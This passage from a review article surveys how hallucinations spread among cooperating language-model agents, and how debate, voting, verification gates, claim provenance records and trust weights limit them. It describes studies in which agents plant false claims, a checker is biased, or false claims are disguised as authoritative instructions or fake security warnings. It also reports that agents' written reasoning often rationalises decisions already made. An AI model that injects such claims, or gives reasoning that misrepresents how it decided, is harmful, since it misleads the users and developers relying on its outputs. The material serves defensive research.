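They also tracked how individual claims changed from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35 per cent of them, weakened 19 per cent, deleted 11 per cent, preserved the hallucination in 21 per cent and made it worse in 7 per cent. In another 4 per cent, it spoiled or removed something true. So the agents did correct some hallucinations, though the categories depend on the same scoring. The deletions and spoiled claims help to explain how accuracy could fall along with the hallucination score.

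The fall could also partly reflect a change of author. Each model's average exactly matches the average for one position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main experiment and LLaMA-3-70B always wrote last in the three-agent chains. A separate test of all six possible orders helps to separate the effect of the author from the effect of position. Chains that ended with LLaMA finished at 0.263 or 0.271, while chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 or 0.338. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 as the first writer, so it did score better when it worked from other models' drafts. That improvement is a little more than half the headline fall, and the rest is plausibly due to LLaMA.

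The three-agent chain had a better hallucination score than a single agent but lower accuracy. The single agent scored 0.417 on hallucination and 0.792 on accuracy. A model that could look up documents had the highest accuracy, 0.815, and a hallucination score of 0.352.

### What happens when someone plants the errors

The errors in these chains arose by chance. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) also introduced false claims deliberately. Six agents, built on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, discussed 1,317 questions from two public test sets for five rounds. One set, TruthfulQA, contains questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions. Jamshidi measured hallucination as the share of claims that are unsupported and incorrect, which is easier to interpret than the combined score. Jamshidi also tested a defence that reduces the influence of unreliable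 agents, but the figures below come from teams without it.

| Condition | Amplification factor |
|---|---|
| No planted claims | 0.94 |
| Two agents plant matching false claims | 1.12 |
| One agent plants false claims | 1.28 |
| The checker is biased towards accepting unsupported claims | 1.45 |

Without an attack, the agents slightly reduced their own hallucinations, but they amplified them under every kind of attack. The experiment can't show which kind is worst, because the amplification factor rises with the number of false claims, and that number differed between attacks. Two conspirators seemed to do less damage than one attacker, but they planted 2,185 false claims, compared with 2,720 for the lone attacker and 3,140 with the corrupted checker.

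A further test varied the share of planted claims. The amplification factor was 1.03 when they made up 5 per cent of the total, 1.24 at 10 per cent and 1.96 at 30 per cent, so a small share was enough to turn net correction into net amplification.

The factor under attack also depended on the network. It was 1.18 in a ring, 1.37 in an all-to-all network and 1.45 in a hub-based network, where a few agents have many links and most have only a few. The low value for the ring fits Xie and colleagues' model of spread. The high value for the hub-based network is more surprising, because the model would predict more spread in an all-to-all network than in a star of the same size. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, errors that started at a hub reached the whole team, which may explain the high value.

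The exact values deserve some caution because the paper's tables disagree. The factor for the clean runs is 0.94 in one table and 1.00 in another. With the corrupted checker, hallucination rises from 0.089 in the first round to 0.164 in the fifth, a factor of 1.84 rather than 1.45. Either way, hallucination changes little in clean runs and grows under attack.

A team can amplify errors and still hallucinate less than a single agent. Jamshidi's undefended team had an amplification factor of 1.34 but finished with a hallucination rate of 11.8 per cent, compared with 13.1 per cent for a single agent. The team's errors grew from a lower starting point. The comparison is limited because it is unclear whether the single agent faced the same planted claims as the team.

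Hallucination in the undefended team also kept increasing with longer exchanges, from 8.2 per cent after one round to 11.8 per cent after five and 16.1 per cent after ten. By the tenth round, the team was doing worse than the single agent.

### Does debate make answers more factual?

In 2023, Du and colleagues proposed multi-agent debate as a way for agents to correct each other. Several copies of a model answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. The idea was that the copies would make different mistakes and notice each other's. Du and colleagues reported that the final answers were more factual than a single model's. In *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, Tillmann (2025) reported that teams often outperformed single agents, and that researchers mainly credited the agents' different perspectives and their feedback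 to each other.

But debate also gives the system more attempts at the question. Three agents answering over three rounds produce nine answers instead of one, so a fairer comparison is a majority vote over nine independent answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) made this comparison with 23 small models. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 percentage points on school mathematics problems, 6.6 on a broad test of knowledge and 5.7 on common-sense questions, but it had no advantage over the majority vote. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange, after which accuracy was flat.

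Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared five debating agents with a vote on the same five agents' first answers. They used seven sets of questions:

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

With Qwen, the vote's lead came entirely from the two sets of arithmetic and school mathematics problems. On the other five sets, two rounds of all-to-all debate averaged 70.3 per cent and the vote 69.1 per cent. On questions about professional medicine, the closest in this collection to a test of factual knowledge, debate did slightly better than the vote with Qwen and slightly worse with Llama. The results support voting as an alternative that needs less computation, but they don't show that debate makes factual answers worse.

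Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose the urn contains six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random, so it is right 60 per cent of the time. After each round, it adds a ball for every answer given in the group, including its own. With five such agents, it adds five balls, and on average three of them are for the right answer. The urn then has an average of nine balls out of 15 for the right answer, which is still 60 per cent.

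A single debate can drift towards the right or the wrong answer, but averaged over many debates, the agents' belief stays where it started. Mathematicians call this a martingale. By contrast, a majority vote on five independent answers, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, is right 68 per cent of the time. Debate followed by a vote can still do well, but in this model the improvement comes from the vote.

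The argument depends on the assumptions that the agents are all alike and that they count answers without assessing the reasons behind them. An agent that quotes the relevant page of the annual report therefore adds one ball to each urn, just like an agent that guesses. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this result with a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate converges on the truth if it begins from a correct answer. Both results can hold because they start from different assumptions about how agents respond to each other.

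### Corrections and abandoned answers

In practice, agents seem to respond to each other's reasons in a way that falls somewhere between these models. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examined 487 cases in which an agent kept its answer after reflecting alone and after seeing only the others' positions, but changed it after reading their full reasoning. The change corrected a wrong answer in 146 cases, replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 166, and swapped one wrong answer for another in the remaining 175.

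The same study then gave agents wrong answers with different kinds of support. Agents adopted the wrong answer in 64 per cent of cases when they saw only the other agents' position, in 78 per cent when it came with invalid or irrelevant reasoning, and in 87 per cent when it came with wrong reasoning about the question. These rates are much higher than normal because the experimenters had selected cases in which agents were easy to sway. The differences between the rates are more informative, and suggest that even a useless argument makes agents more likely to adopt a wrong answer.

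*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that on a set of hard mathematics problems, agents based on Ministral-3-8B gave up a correct answer 70 per cent of the time after reading other agents' work. They were evidently not just following the majority, because agreement fell from 55 per cent when they corrected themselves in isolation to 42 per cent when they debated. One explanation in the study is that the longer context disrupts a model's reasoning, whatever the other agents have written. Among Qwen2.5-7B agents, however, debate raised agreement on the same problems from 73 to 83.5 per cent.

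*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with reflection to separate the effect of other agents' messages from that of extra thinking time. Three copies of a model reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds in each condition, but they received each other's messages only in debate. For two of the three models tested, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the initial answers. For the third, the gain was too small to be sure of. But unanimous wrong answers were more common after debate than after reflection, by 3.1, 7.4 and 3.6 percentage points for the three models.

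Agreement among agents that have debated is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement among independent agents. When three agents started with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement, they settled on the original majority's answer in 73 to 83 per cent of cases. After twelve rounds of debate, their three votes together provided little more evidence than one independent vote.

Batra and colleagues also tested when agents settle on an answer. They stopped agents that had just read the others' messages and made them answer immediately, before writing any reasoning. Of the agents that would later change their answer, 49 to 65 per cent already gave the new one. Under reflection, the figure was 13 to 35 per cent. So in many cases, the reasoning an agent writes after reading the other agents' messages explains a decision it has already made, though it may look like careful reconsideration to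 a developer reading the transcript.

Failed debates often contain this kind of mutual reinforcement. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) classified 100 failures by hand and found that agents had strengthened each other's false assumptions in 65 per cent of them. In another 17 per cent, a correct answer appeared during the debate but the final selection missed it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often debate succeeds. In one successful case from *MAD-Fact* (2025), a system in which agents debate whether statements are true, three agents agreed on a wrong verdict in the first round, but the group still reached the right one.

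Still, a long debate is a sign that the answer may be wrong. The figures in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) imply that about 90 per cent of debates that ended after one round reached the right answer, compared with 45 per cent of longer ones. Agents take longer to agree on hard questions, so the extra rounds may not have caused the errors. The longer debates also produced 61 per cent of all the correct answers.

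Nearly all these debate experiments used small models, mostly with seven to ten billion parameters, and scored final answers. Jang and colleagues' results show why accuracy alone is not enough to measure hallucination. The strongest models of late 2026 may handle disagreement better, but confirming that would require a test that also counts false claims in the reasoning.

### What tips a team towards correction

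Access to independent evidence is probably the most important condition. In the ring, only the researcher could correct the revenue figure, because it had the annual report. Agents can also gain some independence by reading the same source separately. In *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debate about legal questions, teams that corrected a single agent's error usually did so by dividing the analysis. In one example, a single agent missed a clause that made an exception to the general rule, and the team found it. The agents had the legal text, so the one that noticed the exception could point to its wording.

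Looking up further documents can help too. *A Multi-Agent Audit Framework for High-Stakes Reasoning* (2026) tested a team for mental health screening that combined document retrieval with an agent assigned to audit the others' work. The team did better than a single agent on hallucination in 79.5 per cent of direct comparisons, and the auditor contributed more to the reduction than any other component. This is good evidence that the combination reduces hallucination, but a single agent with the same documents might have achieved part of the reduction.

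The choice of models matters more than their variety. In Jamshidi's attacked teams, those with six copies of one model had hallucination rates of 8.8 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 10.4 per cent for Qwen3.8-Max and 14.8 per cent for GPT-5.3. The mixed team, with two agents of each kind, had a rate of 11.8 per cent, which is close to the average of the three uniform teams and worse than the best of them. Different models may make different mistakes, but mixing them brought no overall benefit in this experiment.

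A hierarchy of weak agents can hallucinate much less when a stronger model either handles the proposals or writes the final answer. Jang and colleagues took a hierarchy made up entirely of Llama-3.2-3B and replaced only the agent that wrote the final answer with GPT-5.4-mini. On the exam questions, the share of claims that the references contradicted fell from 14.8 to 4.4 per cent. GPT-5.4-mini working alone had a rate of 4.2 per cent, so the six Llama agents brought no improvement on this measure. When GPT-5.4-mini made and refined the proposals and Llama wrote the final answer, the rate was 3.1 per cent.

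A reliable checker can find errors that the agents miss, but the agents must then correct them. Jang and colleagues tested this by showing each single model a list of its own false claims and asking it to rewrite its explanation. GPT-5.4-mini cut its contradicted claims by 53 per cent, while Llama-3.2-3B made no measurable improvement on any type of error. These results partly match those for teams, where GPT-5.4-mini gained from collaboration and Llama-3.2-3B did worse. However, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash also made good use of the list and still produced more fabrications in a team. The test also gave the models a list of errors that a real team would first have to find.

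An unreliable checker can make the problem worse. In Jamshidi's study, the runs with a biased checker had the highest amplification factor, although they also had the most false claims. An agent that sees a claim marked as verified has less reason to question it.

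## What stops a false claim from spreading between agents?

The error in the €420 million figure is easiest to catch before the analyst uses it, when a program could compare that single number with the annual report. After the writer has turned it into a sentence about a company that doubled its sales, a checker has to work back through the calculation to find the mistake. A verification gate checks claims against evidence when one agent hands its work to the next.

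Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested how much the position of the check matters. Their pipeline is like the pump company's, with one more agent. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer produces a short narrative, and a reviewer checks it for internal consistency without access to the filings. They ran the pipeline on 140 questions about real filings and altered two or three figures in the researcher's output each time. They changed amounts by 15 to 40 per cent and percentages by 3 to 12 points, planting 346 errors in total.

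GPT-4o audited each agent's output for errors without access to the filings and flagged anything suspicious, while a simple program compared the figures in the output with reference values.

| Output checked | Errors GPT-4o found | Errors the program found | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
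| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

More than half of GPT-4o's decline came at the first hand-off, where the analyst turned raw figures into calculated ones. The reviewer made little difference because it mostly edited.

Neither method found 82 of the 346 errors (23.7 per cent) in the final output, and Singh and Pawar describe these as surviving undetected. But the percentages at every stage are based on all 346 errors, including any that an agent had already left out. In a later run with a different model and no checks, only 60.7 per cent of the planted errors were still in the final report. Some of the 82 had probably been left out too, so the table combines errors that became harder to recognise with errors that were no longer there.

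The later run compared three versions of the pipeline. One had no checks, one had a check after the last agent, and one had a gate after each hand-off. The checks all used the same kind of number-matching program, and each gate attached a correction for the next agent.

| | No check | Final check only | Gates at hand-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors left in the report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
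| Reports without a planted error | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Internal consistency, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

This is strong evidence that the gates worked, but weaker evidence that they worked because of their timing. The final check could only record errors, because no agent ran after it to correct them. It did 2.3 points better than no check, which is about the difference that two runs of the same pipeline might show by chance. A fairer comparison would use a final check that sends the report back to the writer with a list of wrong figures, but Singh and Pawar did not test this.

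The gates added about 0.9 seconds per report and rejected a correct value once in 266 interventions. In 87 of those interventions, the next agent dropped the wrong figure but did not insert the right one, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar think these gaps explain the lower consistency score. Some of the difference may be noise, because the score varied by 0.28 between the two versions without corrections. The scoring model did not have the filings, so a fluent report built on a false figure could score well.

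The main practical limitation is that these gates had reference values to check against. In the pump company's chain, someone would have to supply a reliable table of figures from the annual report, and the gate still could not check a claim such as "demand from water utilities is stable". Survival is also measured by searching for the planted number, so a report that says only that sales doubled would apparently count as clean, although it has adopted the false claim.

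### Do errors that pass one gate also pass the next?

The first gate caught 75.4 per cent of the planted errors, the second 51.7 per cent and the third 10.7 per cent. Singh and Pawar subtract each rate from 100 per cent to get three escape probabilities, then multiply them to predict how many errors survive:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The predicted survival rate is 10.6 per cent, but the measured rate was 16.2 per cent. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to errors that the gates missed because an agent had rounded a figure or changed its format. However, the measured escape probabilities already include those misses, so the misses can't explain why the product of the probabilities is too low.

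A better explanation is that the gates tended to catch the same errors. In the paper, 76.9 per cent of the errors triggered at least one gate, so 23.1 per cent passed all three, more than twice the prediction. The first gate missed 85 of the 346 errors. If the other two gates had caught these at their average rates, about 37 would have got through, but 80 did. The second gate raised many alarms, but nearly all were for errors that the first gate had already flagged and the analyst had repeated anyway.

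All three gates ran the same program, so errors that passed the first were much harder to catch at the next two. For example, a change of units that prevents a match at the first gate will probably prevent one at the second.

The final survival rate is below 23.1 per cent because some errors disappeared without triggering any gate. Only 56 were left in the reports, so the agents must have dropped or corrected at least 24 of the 80 that had passed all three gates. The formula treats the gates as independent, which makes its prediction too low, but it also ignores errors that disappear without triggering a gate, which makes the prediction too high, so the two mistakes partly cancel out.

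The same disappearances distort the escape probability of 89.3 per cent at the last gate. Singh and Pawar take it to mean that nearly 90 per cent of errors become unrecoverable once they are part of a narrative. But most of the errors had already gone from the writer's text by then:

| Output checked by the gate | Errors still present | Errors caught | Caught, as a share of those present |
|---|---|---|---|
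| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

The last column assumes that the gates caught only errors still present in the text. On that assumption, the third gate did worse than the others, but it missed 57 per cent of the errors it could have caught, not 89 per cent.

Singh and Pawar advise developers to prioritise the first gate because it detected nearly as many errors as all three together. However, 70.2 per cent of the errors were still in the analyst's output after the first gate's corrections, and 24.6 per cent were in the writer's output after the second gate's. Without gates, the share fell from 92.2 per cent in the analyst's output to 65.9 per cent in the writer's. Repeating a correction therefore seems to help, but no version of the pipeline had only one gate, so how well one would work alone is unknown.

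*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives a general explanation of why repeated checks become less useful. Suppose a system accepts an answer only if *k* checks all approve it, and a particular wrong answer has a chance α of passing each check. It passes all of them with probability α*ᵏ*. Because α differs between errors, the share of wrong answers that pass every check is the average of α*ᵏ* across all wrong answers. The first few checks remove the obvious errors, so those that reach the later checks mostly have a high α.

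In Han's example, half the answers are wrong at the start, and each check on its own catches 70 per cent of the wrong ones. The last column uses an assumed correlation of 0.3 between two checks of the same wrong answer.

| Number of checks | Wrong answers among those accepted, if checks are independent | The same, if checks are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
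| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

If some errors pass every check, adding more checks cannot bring the failure rate below a fixed level. If the checks also reject right answers, adding more can even make the accepted answers worse, because each round may remove right answers faster than the remaining wrong ones. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so the table illustrates the effect but does not predict a real system's error rate. Under this theory, a developer should add a different kind of check, such as one that uses another source of evidence, before adding more of the same.

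### Recording where each claim came from

Gates suit a chain of agents, where each result is handed off at a clear point. When agents talk as a team for several rounds, a claim can reach an agent by many routes, and most claims are not numbers. Xie and colleagues designed a defence for this case that inspects every message before delivery.

A language model splits an agent's message into single claims. A smaller model compares each one with a record of earlier claims, which stores their sources, whether the system has confirmed them, and which claims support or contradict others. A claim that follows from confirmed ones goes through. If a claim contradicts them, the system blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a set number of failed attempts, the system deletes the contradictory claim and sends the rest.

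Most new claims fall in between, and the developer chooses what happens to them. In the "speed" mode, the system labels them as uncertain and delivers them, but does not add them to the confirmed record. In the "balanced" mode, it checks those from influential agents, such as one that summarises the others' work. In the "strict" mode, it checks them all against a knowledge base with the help of GPT-4o-mini. The aim is to lower β and raise δ in the model of spread without changing the network.

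Xie and colleagues tested the defence on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph by inserting one false claim into each task. The claim was a bare statement, an instruction that appeared to come from an authority, or a fake security warning. The defence counted as successful if the final product did not contain the claim. Costs are measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and providers charge for.

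| Defence | Success | Tokens per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 13,212 | 100.6 |
| Speed | 89% | 20,789 | 149.9 |
| Balanced | 93% | 30,947 | 178.5 |
| Strict | 94% | 56,314 | 214.6 |

The 32 per cent is an average of very different results. Self-review kept out about 85 per cent of the bare false claims but only 6 per cent of those presented as authoritative instructions or security warnings. Undefended teams also resisted most bare claims, so the new defence matters most against claims that look official. The speed mode provides most of the improvement. The strict mode raises the success rate by a further five percentage points but uses 2.7 times as many tokens as the speed mode.

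Detecting a false claim achieves little if the system still delivers it. When Xie and colleagues turned off blocking but kept detection, success fell to 3.1 per cent, though the system still used 34,991 tokens per task. When the system judged whole messages instead of single claims, success was 40 per cent, and it also blocked true information in the same message as a false claim.

More checking didn't always help on LangGraph. Against fake security warnings in general-knowledge tasks, the strict mode succeeded in 45 per cent of runs and the speed mode in 82.5 per cent. Against false instructions in data-analysis tasks, the strict mode succeeded in 97.5 per cent and the speed mode in only 20 per cent. One possible reason for the uneven results is that if a false claim passes the strict check, it enters the confirmed record, and later restatements of it go through automatically. The smaller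 model that compares claims with the record is also a weak point, since its judgements matched those of human judges on only 71.2 per cent of a test set.

### Reducing the influence of unreliable agents

A system can also keep track of agents instead of claims. Jamshidi's defence gives each agent a trust weight, which determines how much its final answer counts:

weight = 1 / (1 + λ*H*)

Here *H* is the share of the agent's claims that a checker found false and unsupported, and λ sets how severe the penalty is. With λ = 10, an agent whose claims are 10 per cent false has half the weight of an agent with no false claims. The defence also passes the checker's verdicts to the system and isolates any agent whose share of false claims exceeds a threshold, usually 20 per cent.

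Jamshidi tested the three parts separately and together on teams under attack:

| Defence | Hallucination rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 81.2% |
| Isolation only | 10.4% | 82.9% |
| Trust weights only | 9.7% | 83.6% |
| Checking only | 8.9% | 84.4% |
| All three | 7.2% | 86.7% |

The full defence reduced hallucination by 39 per cent, but false claims still increased slightly over the exchange, with the amplification factor falling from 1.34 to 1.08. It used about 10 per cent more tokens than the undefended team and took 8.7 seconds instead of 7.6. Checking alone used more tokens than the full defence, apparently because isolated agents stop producing text. The paper's overhead comparison gives a hallucination rate of 8.1 per cent for the full defence, so the size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain.

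Lowering the isolation threshold from 20 to 10 per cent reduced hallucination to 6.1 per cent, but it disabled nearly two of the six agents on average, and accuracy fell to 84.1 per cent. Isolation can be especially harmful in a team of specialists. If the system isolated the researcher for its wrong revenue figure, it would lose the only agent that has the annual report.

All three parts depend on the same checker, because the trust weights and the threshold use its verdicts. Jamshidi tested this by making a share of the verdicts wrong at random. Hallucination rose from 7.2 per cent to 8.6 per cent with 10 per cent of verdicts wrong. It reached 11.9 per cent with 30 per cent wrong, at which point the defence no longer helped, and 14.2 per cent with 40 per cent wrong. The actual checker agreed with human annotators on 92.7 per cent of 1,000 claims. That leaves a reasonable margin on the quiz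 questions and popular misconceptions used in the study, but a checker may do worse on subjects where evidence is harder to find.

### Voting on very small steps

Debate lets agents influence one another. Voting on independent answers avoids this, and it works best when answers are short enough for several agents to give exactly the same one. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this idea to an extreme with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

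Each agent in their system, MAKER, makes a single move. It receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns its move and the new position. The system samples several answers to each step until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. If each sample is right with probability *p*, and all wrong samples give the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

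1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*ᵏ*)

If each sample has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, using one agent per move would produce about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. Requiring the chosen move to lead by three votes cuts the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion, and the chance of any mistake in the puzzle to about 0.1 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, with a required lead of three votes, and the system solved the puzzle without an error.

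The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step. But the steps must stay small, because if each agent made many moves at once, two samples would rarely match in full, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per agent.

The calculation assumes that the samples fail independently. To reduce correlated errors, Meyerson and colleagues discarded any answer that was badly formatted or too long. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. When they repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes on a step were both wrong far more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Even with the filter, one step took 18 rounds of voting.

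The puzzle suited the method unusually well because every step had one correct answer and needed only a few facts, all of them true, and the agents received the strategy in advance. A developer could use the same method to extract a revenue figure from a legible page, but votes on an assessment of seasonal risk would not match, because it has no single short answer. If the researcher's note already contains the wrong figure of €420 million, five analysts can vote unanimously for the wrong growth rate.

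Claims of extreme reliability from voting need particular scrutiny. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, a paper from the AI company Lyzr, calculated that if five agents are each wrong 5 per cent of the time, their majority is wrong only about 0.12 per cent of the time. With up to 13 agents, they report 3.4 errors per million steps. They also measured how strongly the agents' errors were correlated, and found a correlation of 0.08 between different model families. For correlated errors, their paper has this upper bound:

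(1 − *ρ*) × error rate if independent + *ρ* × one agent's error rate

With a correlation *ρ* of 0.08, the second term alone is 0.08 × 5 per cent, or 0.4 per cent. That is 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the reported 3.4. The real rate could be below the bound, but the paper's theory does not guarantee the reported rate. Among copies of one model, the correlation was higher, at 0.18 to 0.42 depending on how randomly the model chose its words.

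The way a system combines votes can add errors. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models three leads with three workers each. Suppose four of the nine workers are wrong, two under one lead and two under another. A direct vote gives the right answer by five to four. If each lead passes on only its group's majority, the wrong answer wins by two to one. Passing on the vote counts instead avoids this problem and requires one extra bit per lead.

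*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes using an auditor instead of counting votes. The auditor finds where the agents' lines of reasoning diverge and compares the evidence for each branch from that point, so a minority with better evidence can win. But if all the agents misread a scan in the same way, their reasoning doesn't diverge at that error, and the auditor has nothing to compare there.

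### Structured documents between fixed roles

The oldest of these remedies fixes both the agents' roles and the form of the documents they exchange. In 2023, the software-writing frameworks MetaGPT and ChatDev took their agents through fixed stages. In MetaGPT, a product manager writes a requirements document, an architect turns it into a design, and an engineer writes the code. The reviewer receives all three documents, so it can compare the code with the original requirements instead of relying on the engineer's account of them. Patel and colleagues note that MetaGPT produced more coherent software than systems whose agents simply chatted.

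Consistency between documents does not protect a team of agents from a false premise. The outdated notice that Xie and colleagues planted reached every MetaGPT agent. The first document contained the error, and each later document agreed with the one before it.

More recent proposals would put the source of each claim into the document. For the pump company, the researcher could fill in a form with separate fields for the amount, currency, year, page number and exact wording of the source. The analyst's program would then read the figure from the form without paraphrasing it, and a gate could check it against the cited page. A field for uncertainty would help with confidence laundering. The form still can't hold the sales chart, which needs a different remedy.

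There is little direct evidence on how well this works. Singh and Pawar suggest that typed fields, citations and shared program data might prevent the harmful changes of form altogether, but they did not compare any of these alternatives with their gates. Filling in forms would make the agents less flexible. A researcher that misreads the scan can also still enter the mistaken figure of €420 million in the correct field and cite the correct page.

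### When the checker makes the same mistake

All these remedies work less well if the checker tends to make the same errors as the agent it checks. Han cites a study by Tsui in which 14 open models failed to correct an average of 64.5 per cent of their own errors, but caught the same errors when they appeared to be someone else's. The models evidently had some of the knowledge they needed but failed to use it on their own work. This is a problem for self-review, but somewhat less of one for teams, where a checker agent normally receives claims from another agent.

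A group of different models provides fewer independent judgments than it has models. Kohli's 2026 study, which Han also cites, found that nine leading models from seven families, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Better ways of combining their verdicts did not close the gap. Han also cites evidence that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect, so a checker that was good enough for earlier agents may miss more of the mistakes that stronger ones make.

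A checker without the source can only judge whether a claim is plausible. Singh and Pawar gave five models the researcher's output, where the planted errors were easiest to find, but not the filings. Detection ranged from 51.4 per cent for Llama-3-70B to 87.0 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B. The models caught 71 to 98 per cent of the altered percentages but only 49 to 86 per cent of the altered dollar amounts. A false growth rate of 40 per cent often looks odd, but changing Boeing's costs by 12.8 per cent still gives a believable number.

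Giving the checker the annual report solves this problem only if it can read the report correctly. If the revenue figure is on a blurred page, a second agent that opens the same scan may also misread it as €420 million, even if it runs on a different model. The second agent would be more likely to find the error if it added up the divisions' sales, which appear on another page.

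## Why does coordination get harder as agents are added?

An agent that checks the researcher's scan needs the researcher's note, a copy of the annual report and a recipient for its verdict. Every such remedy adds messages, and agents already use part of their context to read what other agents write. The extra messages take up little context in the pump company's three-agent chain, but in a team of ten or a hundred, communication can take up more of an agent's context than its own work does.

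### The cost of keeping everyone informed

In an all-to-all network of *n* agents, each agent sends a message to the *n* − 1 others every round, so the network carries *n*(*n* − 1) messages per round. Going from 10 agents to 100 multiplies the number of messages by 110. The table assumes that each message has 500 tokens (roughly 375 words). In the star network, each specialist sends the orchestrator one report per round and receives one reply.

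| Agents | Messages per round, all-to-all | Messages per round, star | Tokens read per round by each all-to-all agent, or by the star's orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 90 | 18 | 4,500 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 198 | 49,500 |

Old messages stay in an agent's context unless the system removes them. If each round adds 49,500 tokens, an agent with a 128,000-token context window runs out of space in the third round.

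The star network greatly reduces the total number of tokens read, and each specialist reads only 500. But the orchestrator still reads 49,500, as many as any agent in the all-to-all network, and must also divide the work and combine the results. Specialists that need its reply to continue must wait while it does this.

If the designer limited each report to 50 tokens, the orchestrator of a hundred-agent team would read only 4,950 tokens a round. But 50 tokens is about forty words, and each specialist would have to choose what to include without information about what the other agents will need. A researcher might leave out whether its revenue figure covers the calendar year or the company's financial year, which would cause the same mix-up as in the ten-agent report. A verification gate that compared each number with the filings would not catch this error.

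Agents also coordinate worse when they can't exchange messages at all. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of three agents in a survival game where some tasks require several agents to act at the same moment or in quick succession. Without messages, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on these joint tasks fell from 17.5 to 5.3 per cent of the maximum in the hardest version of the game, while its score on ordinary tasks fell only from 13.8 to 11.6 per cent.

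Skill at the game did not guarantee coordination. GPT-5.4 scored 11.8 per cent on the ordinary tasks, close to Gemini's score, but only 4.2 per cent on the joint ones. This experiment shows how much agents can depend on messages, but not how that dependence changes with team size.

### Divided knowledge and out-of-date files

Each agent has its own context, so a larger team usually spreads the relevant information across more contexts. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a log in which a phone agent had the required username format but did not send it to the supervisor agent. The supervisor did not request it and kept trying to log in with the wrong format until the task failed. A standard message format would not have helped, because the phone agent never put the information into a message. Cemri and colleagues think that agents are poor at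 working out what information other agents need.

Agents can also duplicate work when they have no information about what the others are doing. Suppose there are 50 unread filings, and each agent picks one at random. With three agents, the chance that at least two pick the same filing is about 6 per cent. With ten, it is about 62 per cent, because 45 pairs of agents could clash instead of three. An orchestrator can prevent this by assigning the filings, but it has to keep track of every assignment. The orchestrator can also leave gaps, as when no agent in the pump company's team was told to cover debt.

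Shared files reduce the number of messages, but agents can overwrite each other's work. Suppose two research agents open the same empty table of regional sales. One fills in the figure for Asia and saves the table. The other still has the empty version in its context, fills in Europe and saves that. If the system keeps the last saved version, the figure for Asia is lost, and neither agent has any sign of it.

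A file can also change after an agent has read it. If the analyst reads the €420 million figure and the researcher then corrects the table, the wrong figure remains in the analyst's context until it rereads the file. When more agents write to the same files, each agent's copy goes out of date sooner.

### Can agents combine what they know?

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks that none of them can solve alone. It splits a dataset evenly among 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents and asks each one to submit the answer for the whole dataset. The dataset grows with the team, so each agent's share stays the same size. The agents have up to 100 rounds and decide whom to contact and what to share.

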